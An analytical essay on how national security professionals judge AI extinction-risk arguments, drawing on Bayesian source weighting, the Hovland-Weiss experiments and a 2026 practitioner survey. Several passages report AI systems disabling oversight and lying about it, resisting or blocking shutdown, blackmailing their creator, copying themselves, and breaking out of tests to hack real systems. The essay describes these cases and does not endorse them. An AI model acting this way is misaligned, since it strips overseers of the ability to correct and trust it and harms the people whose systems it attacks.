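# The Credibility of AI Extinction-Risk Arguments Among National Security Professionals

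## The argument, the audience and how a source affects belief

The extinction-risk argument is that people could lose control of very capable artificial intelligence (AI), and that this could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised this concern in the early decades of computing. It reached a wide audience in 2023, when several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

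People often doubt the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and some of their doubt may have little to do with the argument's content. It sounds like science fiction, and opponents call the people who make it doomers. Many of those people have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, went to prison for fraud. These associations matter a good deal when the listeners are soldiers, intelligence officers and diplomats, because their governments would have to act on the warning. To find out how much the associations matter, researchers need to state the claim clearly and separate disagreement with it from distrust of the speaker.

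### The argument in three steps

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, limits the term to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

1. AI comes to act outside human control. Companies build systems that outperform people at research, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans, because such systems are useful. Nobody has a reliable way to give them exactly the goals their builders intend. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so some of these systems seek power and resist correction.
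2. This causes a catastrophe. The systems are too capable for people to contain, and the damage grows until humanity can no longer decide its own future.
3. Humanity dies out.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents a widely cited version of the argument. It assumes AI systems that beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world. This is a weaker assumption than the superintelligence some writers assume, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the six to estimate the chance that nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered by 2070. He counts that outcome as an existential catastrophe even if not everyone dies. His estimate was about 5 percent, which he raised to more than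 10 percent a year later.

People often treat the three steps as one, but each can fail even when the one before it holds. Loss of control need not be catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that even a permanent loss of control will not always end in extinction or catastrophe, though it expects the results to be bad. Catastrophe can also happen without any loss of control, for instance if terrorists use an AI system that follows their instructions to make a weapon. People may also give up control deliberately, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the intentional release of highly autonomous systems among the possible causes of loss of control.

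Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, the research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined the last step. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explained that he and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They found that even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. Disease came closer, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and isolated communities would be hard to reach. They also found that a few hundred megatons of certain very potent greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. To cause extinction, an AI system would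 need to have that aim, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it, and be able to keep going after society collapsed. Vermeer concluded that this would be very hard, but that it is "not absurd" to think AI could do it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI system that had already taken control would face no deadline and could use people against one another. This reply assumes that human society has already lost, whereas Vermeer pictured a working society under attack. Much of the third step therefore depends on how complete the failure in the first step was.

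An official who expects an AI system to escape its operators' control and damage a power grid accepts the first step of the argument, and perhaps the second, but doesn't need to have a view on extinction. How likely an outcome is and how severe it would be are also separate questions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that people tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, even though a small chance of a very severe outcome can deserve as much worry as a likely but milder one.

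### The audience and its habits of judgment

National security professionals are serving and former military officers, intelligence officers and diplomats, together with defense and foreign-policy officials and the think-tank experts who advise them. Their backgrounds differ widely, but many of them have to decide which warnings to believe, and their institutions have written rules for doing so.

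One such rule is the Admiralty Code, which defense and security organizations have used widely since the 1940s (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). An analyst gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, and a number for the credibility of the information, from 1 for the most credible to 5 for improbable. F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot tell. The analyst should judge the two separately, because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is credible. In practice analysts are less careful, and according to *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on intelligence from human informants, they reportedly give most sources a B2, which sounds favorable without sounding overconfident.

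American analysts also work under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive requires analysts to describe a source's access, expertise, motivation and possible bias. When a listener with that training asks who pays an AI researcher, they are following procedure and not necessarily being hostile.

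Analysts assess the threat from a foreign state by its capabilities and intentions. This approach is hard to apply to AI because a program has no cabinet discussions or war plans for spies to obtain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require AI systems with the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. Propensity is a near equivalent of intent, and researchers can study it in a system's behavior without assuming that the system is conscious.

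People who buy weapons based on trial results know how to read test evidence. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. According to the February 2026 report, such capabilities are early signs and fall below the level needed for loss of control. By August, the Singapore Consensus could draw on more studies, including work on AI systems that resist shutdown or copy themselves, and it called for continuous monitoring of models with advanced cyberattack skills.

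Intelligence analysis is also meant to help officials make decisions. ODNI tells analysts to examine alternatives where an improbable event could have a high impact, which favors the extinction-risk argument. It also tells them to explain what a judgment means for the people who will use it. That instruction is harder to satisfy, because a warning with no date, named actor or recommended action gives an official little to act on, even if it is sound.

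Intelligence analysts have sometimes trusted their sources too little and sometimes too much. Israeli intelligence ignored human sources who reported Egypt's plan to attack in 1973. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts believed trusted sources about mobile weapons laboratories and gave too little weight to how implausible the story was. Still, skeptics are right most of the time because, as the CIA analyst Zlotnick observed in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the hypothesis that nothing will change usually proves true. It is hard to catch the rare exceptions without raising constant false alarms.

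### Effective altruism, FTX and the word doomer

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its donors have funded much of the work on AI risk.

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors. It collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave it as an example of name-calling in an online debate that was becoming tribal.

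### How a rational listener weighs a warning

A listener who cannot check the argument in detail can still treat the warning itself as evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the size of the change. The CIA once sponsored research on whether the rule could improve its analysis, and Zlotnick, who took part, described it in this form:

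posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds before the warning, and the posterior odds are those after it. For a warning, the likelihood ratio is

P(speaker warns if the danger is real) ÷ P(speaker warns if it is not)

Zlotnick's example was a report of foreign troops moving near a border. If such a movement is twice as likely when war is coming as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. If it is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the report has no value as evidence, however alarming it looks.

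Suppose a listener initially gives the danger a probability of 2 percent, or odds of 1 to 49. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real speaker or audience.

Consider a listener who initially thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the danger is real. A reticent official would warn with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not, so the official's warning multiplies the listener's odds by 10 and raises the listener's estimate to about 17 percent. A campaigner would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.45 if it were not. The campaigner is far less likely to miss a real danger, but the campaigner's warning only doubles the odds, and the listener ends at about 4 percent. The official's warning has more effect because the official rarely raises false alarms.

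Additional speakers add evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose ten speakers each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If each reached the conclusion separately, the ratios multiply to about 58 and the listener's probability rises to about 54 percent. If all ten are repeating one person's view, they should count as one speaker, and the probability rises only to about 3 percent. Real groups fall somewhere between, and ten speakers who are equivalent to three independent ones would bring the listener to about 6 percent.

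| What the listener hears | Likelihood ratio | Probability, from a start of 2 percent | ODNI's term for that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reticent official | 10 | about 17 percent | very unlikely |
| One campaigner | 2 | about 4 percent | almost no chance |
| Ten independent witnesses | about 58 | about 54 percent | roughly even chance |
| Ten witnesses counted as one voice | 1.5 | about 3 percent | almost no chance |

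*From Unreliable Sources* gives an example of how strong the evidence from independent sources can be. Two informants who cannot remember a seven-digit code each guess it, and their guesses match. If neither has heard the other, and no familiar phone number explains the match, the chance of coincidence is one in ten million, so two sources that are worthless individually have together produced knowledge. Agreement among warnings about AI is much weaker evidence, because a warning is closer to a yes or a no than to a seven-digit number, and people can easily agree on a yes by chance or because the view is fashionable.

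The three associations enter this calculation at different points. Resemblance to science fiction lowers the prior. If it lowers the listener's prior from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the same reticent official raises the probability to only about 2 percent instead of 17 percent. Shared funding makes the witnesses seem less independent, so a listener who believes that one group of donors backs all ten moves from 54 percent toward 3 percent. The witnesses are still independent if they formed their views separately and were funded because they already agreed, but an outsider can't easily distinguish this from a donor hiring ten people to agree.

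Calling a speaker a doomer implies that they would warn of the danger whether or not it was real, which raises the denominator of the ratio. If the probability of a warning is 0.9 either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate stays at 2 percent.

A warning against the speaker's own interest has the opposite effect. Someone who stands to lose money, a career or the goodwill of colleagues by speaking is unlikely to raise a false alarm, so the ratio is large. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic look like an example, since they signed the 2023 statement about a technology that they sell. But a listener may suspect that talk of extinction advertises the product's power, in which case signing does not go against the signers' interest and proves little. Similarly, a general or an agency head has a motive to find a threat when asking for money to meet it, but not when warning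 about a system that the service badly wants to buy.

### What happens when only the source changes

A speaker's identity affects listeners, even though they don't multiply odds in their heads, and psychologists have long known how to show this. In the classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students short articles on four disputed topics, attributing the same article to different sources for different students. One topic was whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine. Some students saw the article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 percent of the class had rated trustworthy, and others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which about 1 percent trusted.

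Across all four topics, a net 23.0 percent of readers moved toward the article's position when it was attributed to a source the experimenters had chosen as credible, compared with 6.6 percent for the other sources. On submarines, the figures were 36 percent for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. The effect did not hold for every topic, since the gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine on the future of movie theaters. Both groups learned the facts about equally well, answering 84.0 and 81.5 percent of quiz questions correctly, so readers of the distrusted sources understood the argument but were less likely to accept it.

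Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Agreement with the credible sources had fallen and agreement with the others had grown, leaving net changes of about 12 and 14 percent respectively. Hovland and Weiss called this a sleeper effect. They suggested that people stop connecting an argument with its source, so they lose their reason for rejecting it but still remember some of its content.

Such a recovery could help advocates with an image problem, but Hovland and Weiss expected none when a communicator and a position are so closely linked that anyone who thinks of the issue also thinks of the source. Extinction from AI may be such an issue, if mentioning it brings doomers or effective altruists to mind. The evidence is also narrow. The main analysis rests on 61 students, who read what an experimenter handed them, and none of the evidence concerned officials who receive classified briefings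 and have budgets to defend.

### Credibility discount and disagreement on the merits

A credibility discount is the part of disbelief that comes from who makes an argument or from what people associate with it. The rest is disagreement on the merits, which is common. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique, accepts that power might be useful for many goals but argues that advocates must also show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would pursue power even if doing so disempowered humanity. The strength of this objection does not depend on any association with effective altruism.

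Field found a similar division among 111 AI experts. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn it off, while others saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The skeptics were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, so they may disagree partly because they hadn't seen the full argument. However, only about 10 percent of the people Field approached replied, and most of the safety researchers who did came through a single fellowship program.

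Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) observed that policymakers tended to dismiss the concern as overblown and speculative, and it largely approved of their priorities. It based this on claims about AI itself, that progress had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. Much of that is now out of date. New developments in AI can weaken an objection to the argument's merits, but they will not by themselves improve a listener's low opinion of the people who predicted them.

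In a real conversation, it is hard to separate doubt about a source from doubt about the claim. Zlotnick described how analysts in 1962 might doubt Cuban refugees who said they had seen missiles near Havana. The doubt looked like a judgment about refugees, but it could easily have come from the belief that Moscow would never do anything so foolish. Likewise, an official who dismisses a warning because it comes from "doomers" may have rejected the claim first and applied the label afterward. Discounting a source is sometimes correct. If a speaker raises the alarm at everything, the warning should get a low likelihood ratio. References to science fiction are the hardest to interpret. A listener may think AI takeover improbable for good technical reasons and mention a film only as shorthand, or the film may be the whole reason.

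Researchers can separate the effect of an argument from the effect of its messenger as Hovland and Weiss did, by keeping the words the same and changing only the name attached to them. Any difference in belief is then a messenger effect, and disbelief that persists under every name probably comes from the content or from associations it carries. Hovland and Weiss had no neutral source for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from trust in Oppenheimer and how much from distrust of *Pravda*. An experiment that finds a general more persuasive than an activist has the same problem unless some subjects read the warning with no name on it.

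## What national security professionals say about loss of control

In 2026 researchers asked 111 American national security practitioners to estimate the chance of losing control of AI, and most gave a figure of 10 percent or higher. This suggests that warnings about AI have not lost all credibility with officials. Far fewer expected a catastrophe, and most thought extinction very unlikely.

### The 2026 survey of practitioners

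*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the survey, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran with help from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects expert predictions. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked respondents to suggest other people (snowball recruitment). The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. It had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered $150 to everyone who finished. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online.

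About 87 percent of the respondents had worked for the US government or still did, for a median of ten years. Of these, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 21 percent in the intelligence agencies. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quoted Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who said her organization had found this group very difficult to reach.

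Three of the questions roughly match the three steps of the extinction-risk argument.

| Outcome | Period | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median 33 percent; the middle half ranged from 15 to 75 percent |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent |
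| AI drives humanity extinct | Within 50 years | A majority gave a probability below 1 percent |

The probabilities fall at each step even though the periods get longer. Someone who gave the median answer on control and 1 percent on extinction would believe that at most about one loss of control in 33 ends in human extinction. So the typical respondent took the first step of the argument seriously and doubted the last one, much as Vermeer did at RAND.

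Answers on loss of control varied widely and clustered at the high and low ends, perhaps because respondents understood the question differently. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it", but sets no minimum scale. A respondent who pictured one rogue program copying itself around the internet could reasonably give a much higher number than one who pictured the end of human government.

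Respondents also expected very capable AI soon, with a median estimate of 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain. Eighty percent expected it by 2035. The median estimate for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty respondents said AI would never reach it. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before human-level AI, and 39 percent were skeptical.

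Respondents worried more about misuse by adversaries than about loss of control. Asked to rank the top three threats from AI to US national security, 72 percent included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Thirty-nine percent included humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, and the same share included security flaws in the systems themselves. In written comments, several respondents described people slowly losing oversight of AI, not a sudden escape. One worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and about the loss of human skills. This could still end in loss of control if people eventually could no longer correct the systems they relied on.

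### The level of risk respondents would accept

IST gave the most publicity to the responses to its question about how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group of respondents, 35 percent, said less than 1 percent. Another 26 percent would accept a risk of 5 percent or more, including 12 percent who would accept 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a figure.

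Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with the same person's estimate of the danger, and found that 61 percent put the chance of a catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. However, only 56 people had given a concrete answer to both questions, so the 61 percent is about 34 people, or three in ten of the full sample. Only 45 percent of the 56 clearly thought the risk too high, placing it in a higher range than their limit. Another 16 percent placed it in the same range, and 39 percent placed it lower.

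Some of IST's own summaries overstate the findings. The press release says 33 percent of respondents expect AI to escape human control, but 33 percent was the median probability respondents gave. At the launch event, according to Mauro, the lead author described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A median of 33 percent means at least half of them thought this probably wouldn't happen.

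### What the sample can show

IST invited people it knew or could reach through them, rather than trying to draw a representative sample. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who see AI as an important policy issue. About 93 percent of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. National security professionals who never think about AI had little chance of being invited. The foreword presents the sample size as a guard against bias, but inviting more people from the same networks would not remove this bias.

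Nonresponse could have substantially inflated these results. About 97 of the 111 respondents, or 87 percent, gave a probability of loss of control of at least 10 percent, assuming that nearly everyone answered the question. If all 239 invitees who did not finish the survey would have given a lower probability, the share among all invitees would be roughly 28 percent. Under the same assumption, the share who gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would fall from 26 percent to about 8 percent. This assumption is extreme, so the true shares among invitees are probably higher. The invitees were also not a cross-section of the profession.

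The survey was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and published a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A funder cannot easily change respondents' answers, but its interests can affect which questions researchers ask and which results they stress. The overstatements in IST's publicity all make the respondents sound more alarmed than they were. But the researchers also published the low estimates for extinction and the objections of skeptics, and described their methods in enough detail for others to find the weaknesses.

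The survey also has smaller problems. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favored those near the top of a list. Respondents who were interviewed may have given more respectable answers than they would have alone, though the authors doubt that this changed the overall results. All the respondents were based in the United States, so the survey does not measure opinion in other countries, such as Britain or China.

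Even with these limits, the survey shows that dozens of experienced insiders take loss of control seriously, which refutes the claim that only activists and AI researchers do. IST also kept the answers confidential, which is useful because officials may hold views they would not express in public.

The survey cannot show how the wider profession reacts to the extinction-risk argument. IST did not present the argument to anyone or vary who made it, whereas Hovland and Weiss varied the stated source of their articles. Officials who ignored the invitation could be applying a large credibility discount, as could respondents who would have given higher estimates if they had trusted the people warning them.

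### The incidents of July and August 2026

The survey closed days before the first of several directly relevant incidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that in July and August 2026, companies and researchers disclosed cases in which advanced AI models broke through the boundaries of their tests and acted against real computer systems. Models carried out entire hacks without human help, deceived people, and secretly worked together on difficult tasks. Specialists had known that such abilities were possible in theory.

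An incident can count for more than a warning to a listener who weighs evidence in the way described earlier. A breakout from a test shows that the model is capable of it, while people can issue warnings whether or not the danger is real. How much weight an incident deserves depends on its cause. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what the test instructions said, because a model that attacks a real system after badly written instructions is less worrying than one that does so against clear orders. Either way, the incidents are evidence for the first step of the argument, but they provide little evidence about whether a loss of control would kill millions of people, and less about whether it would cause extinction.

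Political reactions came quickly. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, and advocacy groups called for a federal investigation. In August, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed a letter warning that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. These reactions came from politicians, campaigners and the industry, so they are weak evidence about opinion in the military or the intelligence agencies. Tkeshelashvili was sure that the incidents would have influenced the survey's results, so those results are best read as a baseline from before the incidents.

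Some foreign-policy experts relied on other evidence. Gordon Goldstein's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, drew on laboratory tests and disclosures by AI companies. In one test, a model tried to blackmail its creator after learning it would be shut down, and in another, a model wrote code to block its own shutdown. Goldstein called this a crisis of control, and he used the same phrase for the danger that malicious people will use AI to make weapons. An official who agrees that AI is "out of control" may mean either loss of control or misuse, which need different remedies.

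### Objections that do not depend on the speaker

Some survey respondents gave reasons for doubt that did not depend on who made the argument. A common one was that current systems do not work well enough. In written comments, respondents called large language models highly unreliable and complained that they make things up. One thought AI should have no part in national security or intelligence decisions.

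This is a good reason to doubt that today's AI could carry out a long and complicated plan to seize power, but unreliable systems can also cause disasters. Of the 42 people who answered the survey's questions on nuclear weapons, 62 percent ranked mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations among their top three concerns, and the outcome they feared most in the comments was accidental nuclear war. One respondent held both views, writing that people were "vastly overestimating the gains" from current AI and vastly underestimating the risks. The objection also depends on when it was made, because the respondents were judging the systems of mid-2026, before they could have known that models had hacked real targets unaided.

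Other respondents blamed industry hype. They wrote that companies define artificial general intelligence to suit themselves and use the term to attract investment, and a few rejected it as a basis for policy. Part of this is distrust of the source, which belongs to the credibility discount. But one respondent complained that AI companies' models "fail drastically in NatSec settings today", a claim about performance that could be checked. An official who has watched a product fail would still have reason to doubt it even if a trusted general praised it.

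Many professionals also face more immediate threats. Hostile states already use AI for disinformation, and the 42 respondents to the cybersecurity questions mostly expected AI to favor attackers over defenders. Time and money spent on a possible loss of control cannot go to these problems. Still, respondents could choose only three top threats, so those who chose misuse did not necessarily reject loss of control. The remedies also overlap. Several respondents pointed out that poor cybersecurity makes many other AI risks worse, including loss of control.

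The lack of independent test evidence may be the hardest objection to answer. Respondents wrote that the government cannot evaluate advanced AI itself and must take companies' claims on faith. Without independent tests, officials have no good way to check a company's claim that its model is safe or a critic's claim that it is dangerous. None of the cybersecurity respondents was highly confident that people could rein in a cyber AI that had gone beyond its assigned task. About 28 percent were somewhat confident, 26 percent were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

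### The safety-engineering critique

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants have long experience judging what counts as evidence of safety. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) use that experience to attack how AI companies and AI safety organizations talk about risk. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

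According to Khlaaf and Myers West, elected representatives and regulators should first decide how much risk society will tolerate. Engineers then work out what could go wrong with a particular system in a particular setting and produce evidence that the risk falls below the agreed limit. The argument that connects this evidence to the limit is called a safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West credit the approach largely to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to a risk of no more than about 100 deaths per million per year, roughly the risk they accept in ordinary life.

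Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. A company may promise that its model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or stating how low the probability must be. By contrast, the highest category of one standard scale requires that a safety system fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A company may also test a model on general puzzles, although no aviation authority would certify a "generic" vehicle for every use. Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risk from AI as speculative, and they believe that talk of it and of an arms race with China gives governments an excuse to rush unproven systems into military use.

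The objection that extinction warnings lack a testable claim is mainly about the merits of the argument. It would apply to a four-star general just as it applies to a technology executive. It also fits the habits of people who buy weapons.

The best reply starts from the paper's definition of safety, under which a system must not affect its environment in a hazardous way, "including due to the system intent itself". A model that leaves its test environment and attacks someone else's computers is such a hazard, and one that has been observed since the summer of 2026. Safety engineering also depends on testing, and engineers assume that a component behaves the same way whether or not anyone is examining it. If a model can deceive its operators, good test results are weaker evidence that it is safe.

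Starr's limit also makes the survey's low extinction estimates look less reassuring. A 1 percent chance that everyone dies within 50 years is equivalent to an average of about 200 deaths per million people per year, twice the limit. A 0.5 percent chance would equal the limit. An official who calls extinction very unlikely may therefore still be accepting more risk than engineers would allow from a nuclear plant, even without giving extra weight to the loss of humanity as a whole.

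Khlaaf and Myers West could answer that the 1 percent is a guess, because engineers estimate a pump's failure rate from the records of many pumps, and there are no such records for AI takeovers. This objection is fair, so the calculation cannot prove that the risk is unacceptable, but it does show that the critics' own method gives no reason to ignore the problem. People worried about loss of control could also demand the precise claims and independent tests that the critics want.

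### Unfamiliarity as an explanation

Officials may also reject the extinction-risk argument because they have never heard it properly explained. Field's survey of AI experts gives this idea some support, since the skeptics in it knew the least about safety research. About 63 percent of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the claim, in the argument's first step, that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek power. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it.

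But the overall correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak, at −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. Worry about AI may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Field's sample included safety researchers, who know the concepts and worry about the risks as part of their work, and their answers could account for much of the correlation.

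Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each participant one of four texts, including an explanation of the danger by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, and a longer briefing might do more than one short reading. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that officials will change their minds as soon as someone explains the argument to them.

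Respondents to the IST survey knew far more about AI policy than most of their colleagues, and a majority still put the probability of extinction below 1 percent. Unfamiliarity with AI is therefore unlikely to explain their doubts, although IST did not test whether they knew the extinction argument itself. Unfamiliarity could explain more of the doubt among other officials. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise, and one wrote that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI". These are specialists' opinions of people outside their specialty, and IST did not survey those people to check them.

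### The cost of falling behind and official policy

An official can accept every argument about loss of control and still conclude that moving slowly would be worse. The clearest statement of this view comes from the AI strategy of the US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department is now called. The secretary, who signed the strategy on 9 January, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it.

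The strategy turns this judgment into orders. The secretary wants the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves the military little time to test them once they are out. Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war", and a new board meets monthly to remove barriers and can waive any requirement not set by law. The secretary also lists test and evaluation among the processes that officials must clear of "blockers", which could mean faster testing or less of it. In the IST survey, about three-quarters of respondents had rated testing and evaluation as an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, a larger share than for any other measure.

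Other officials hold similar views. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department used too little AI in the past. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, a Navy strategy repeats the judgment about imperfect alignment and calls for running AI agents on warships that may be cut off from outside communication. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to rewrite its autonomous weapons policy and adopt advanced models faster.

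The case for speed is strongest when the danger is an ordinary military one. If a rival's AI can find targets or break into networks faster, delay could lead to deaths and perhaps defeat in a war. The case weakens as the possible loss of control becomes more serious, because a country gains nothing by being the first to build a system that nobody can stop. The January strategy does not explain what the secretary meant by "imperfect alignment." The phrase could refer to a system that escapes its operators, or only to a chatbot that makes mistakes or refuses lawful requests, and the strategy elsewhere criticizes restrictions that companies place on their models. The strategy is therefore uncertain evidence of what the Pentagon thinks about loss of control. It also does not support Khlaaf and Myers West's fear that talk of existential risk would provide the excuse for lower standards, because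 the secretary justified speed by the race with adversaries and did not mention existential risk.

The British government later took a different position in public. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might be unable to understand or control. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. Under its proposed terms, people would be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and independent experts would check how developers manage the risks.

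Burnham is a politician, not a career security official, but he relied partly on a government body with technical staff, the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had briefed him on the growing risks and published its letter at his request. In the letter, it described current safety methods as having "significant limitations" and said there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a skeptic could attribute some of his concern to the industry. The institute's assessment is harder to dismiss in that way because the institute does not sell AI.

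The American strategy weighs the risks of imperfect alignment against the risks of delay, while Burnham treats human control as something governments should not trade away. The two governments could agree on how likely a loss of control is and still disagree on this point. Timing also matters, since the Pentagon published its strategy six months before the summer's incidents and Burnham spoke after them. Most of the American practitioners in the IST survey wanted something between the extremes. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38 percent preferred a balance, 32 percent leaned toward or strongly favored safety, and 29 percent leaned toward or strongly favored speed, including only 2 percent who strongly favored it.

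## Association with science fiction

An official can dismiss the extinction-risk argument because it sounds like the plot of a film, without weighing speed against safety. The film is usually *The Terminator*, in which Skynet, a computer network that runs American defenses, becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humanity. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2020) that the Terminator is the first thing that comes up when people discuss such weapons. He also wondered, in a book passage quoted by the Estonian defense think tank ICDS (2018), whether people would fear the weapons at all if the films had not prepared them to.

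Some people complain that science fiction frightens the public with dangers that don't exist, while others complain that it makes a real danger easy to laugh off. Only the second effect would produce a credibility discount.

### How the association lowers belief

In 2017 Elon Musk told a conference of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization. A week later a columnist responded with *Is Artificial Intelligence an Existential Threat?* in The Cipher Brief, a news site that covers the intelligence world. The columnist, who claimed no expertise in AI, told readers to think of Skynet and then raised objections that apply mainly to an AI like that. The columnist argued that programmers were unlikely to create a self-aware machine with malevolent intent because scientists barely understand human consciousness.

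The extinction-risk argument requires only a machine for which power would be useful in reaching its goals, not a conscious or malevolent one. The columnist argued against a weaker claim taken from the film, and a reader who knew only the column would think that the warning depended on machines becoming conscious.

Other parts of the column addressed the merits. The columnist thought the danger so distant that it might never arrive, doubted that America's adversaries would keep an agreement, and pointed out that inspectors can see missiles but not a small team writing code. The first objection now looks weaker, since the typical respondent to the IST survey expects human-level AI soon, but verification remains a problem. The columnist thus mixed a credibility discount with ordinary disagreement, probably without noticing.

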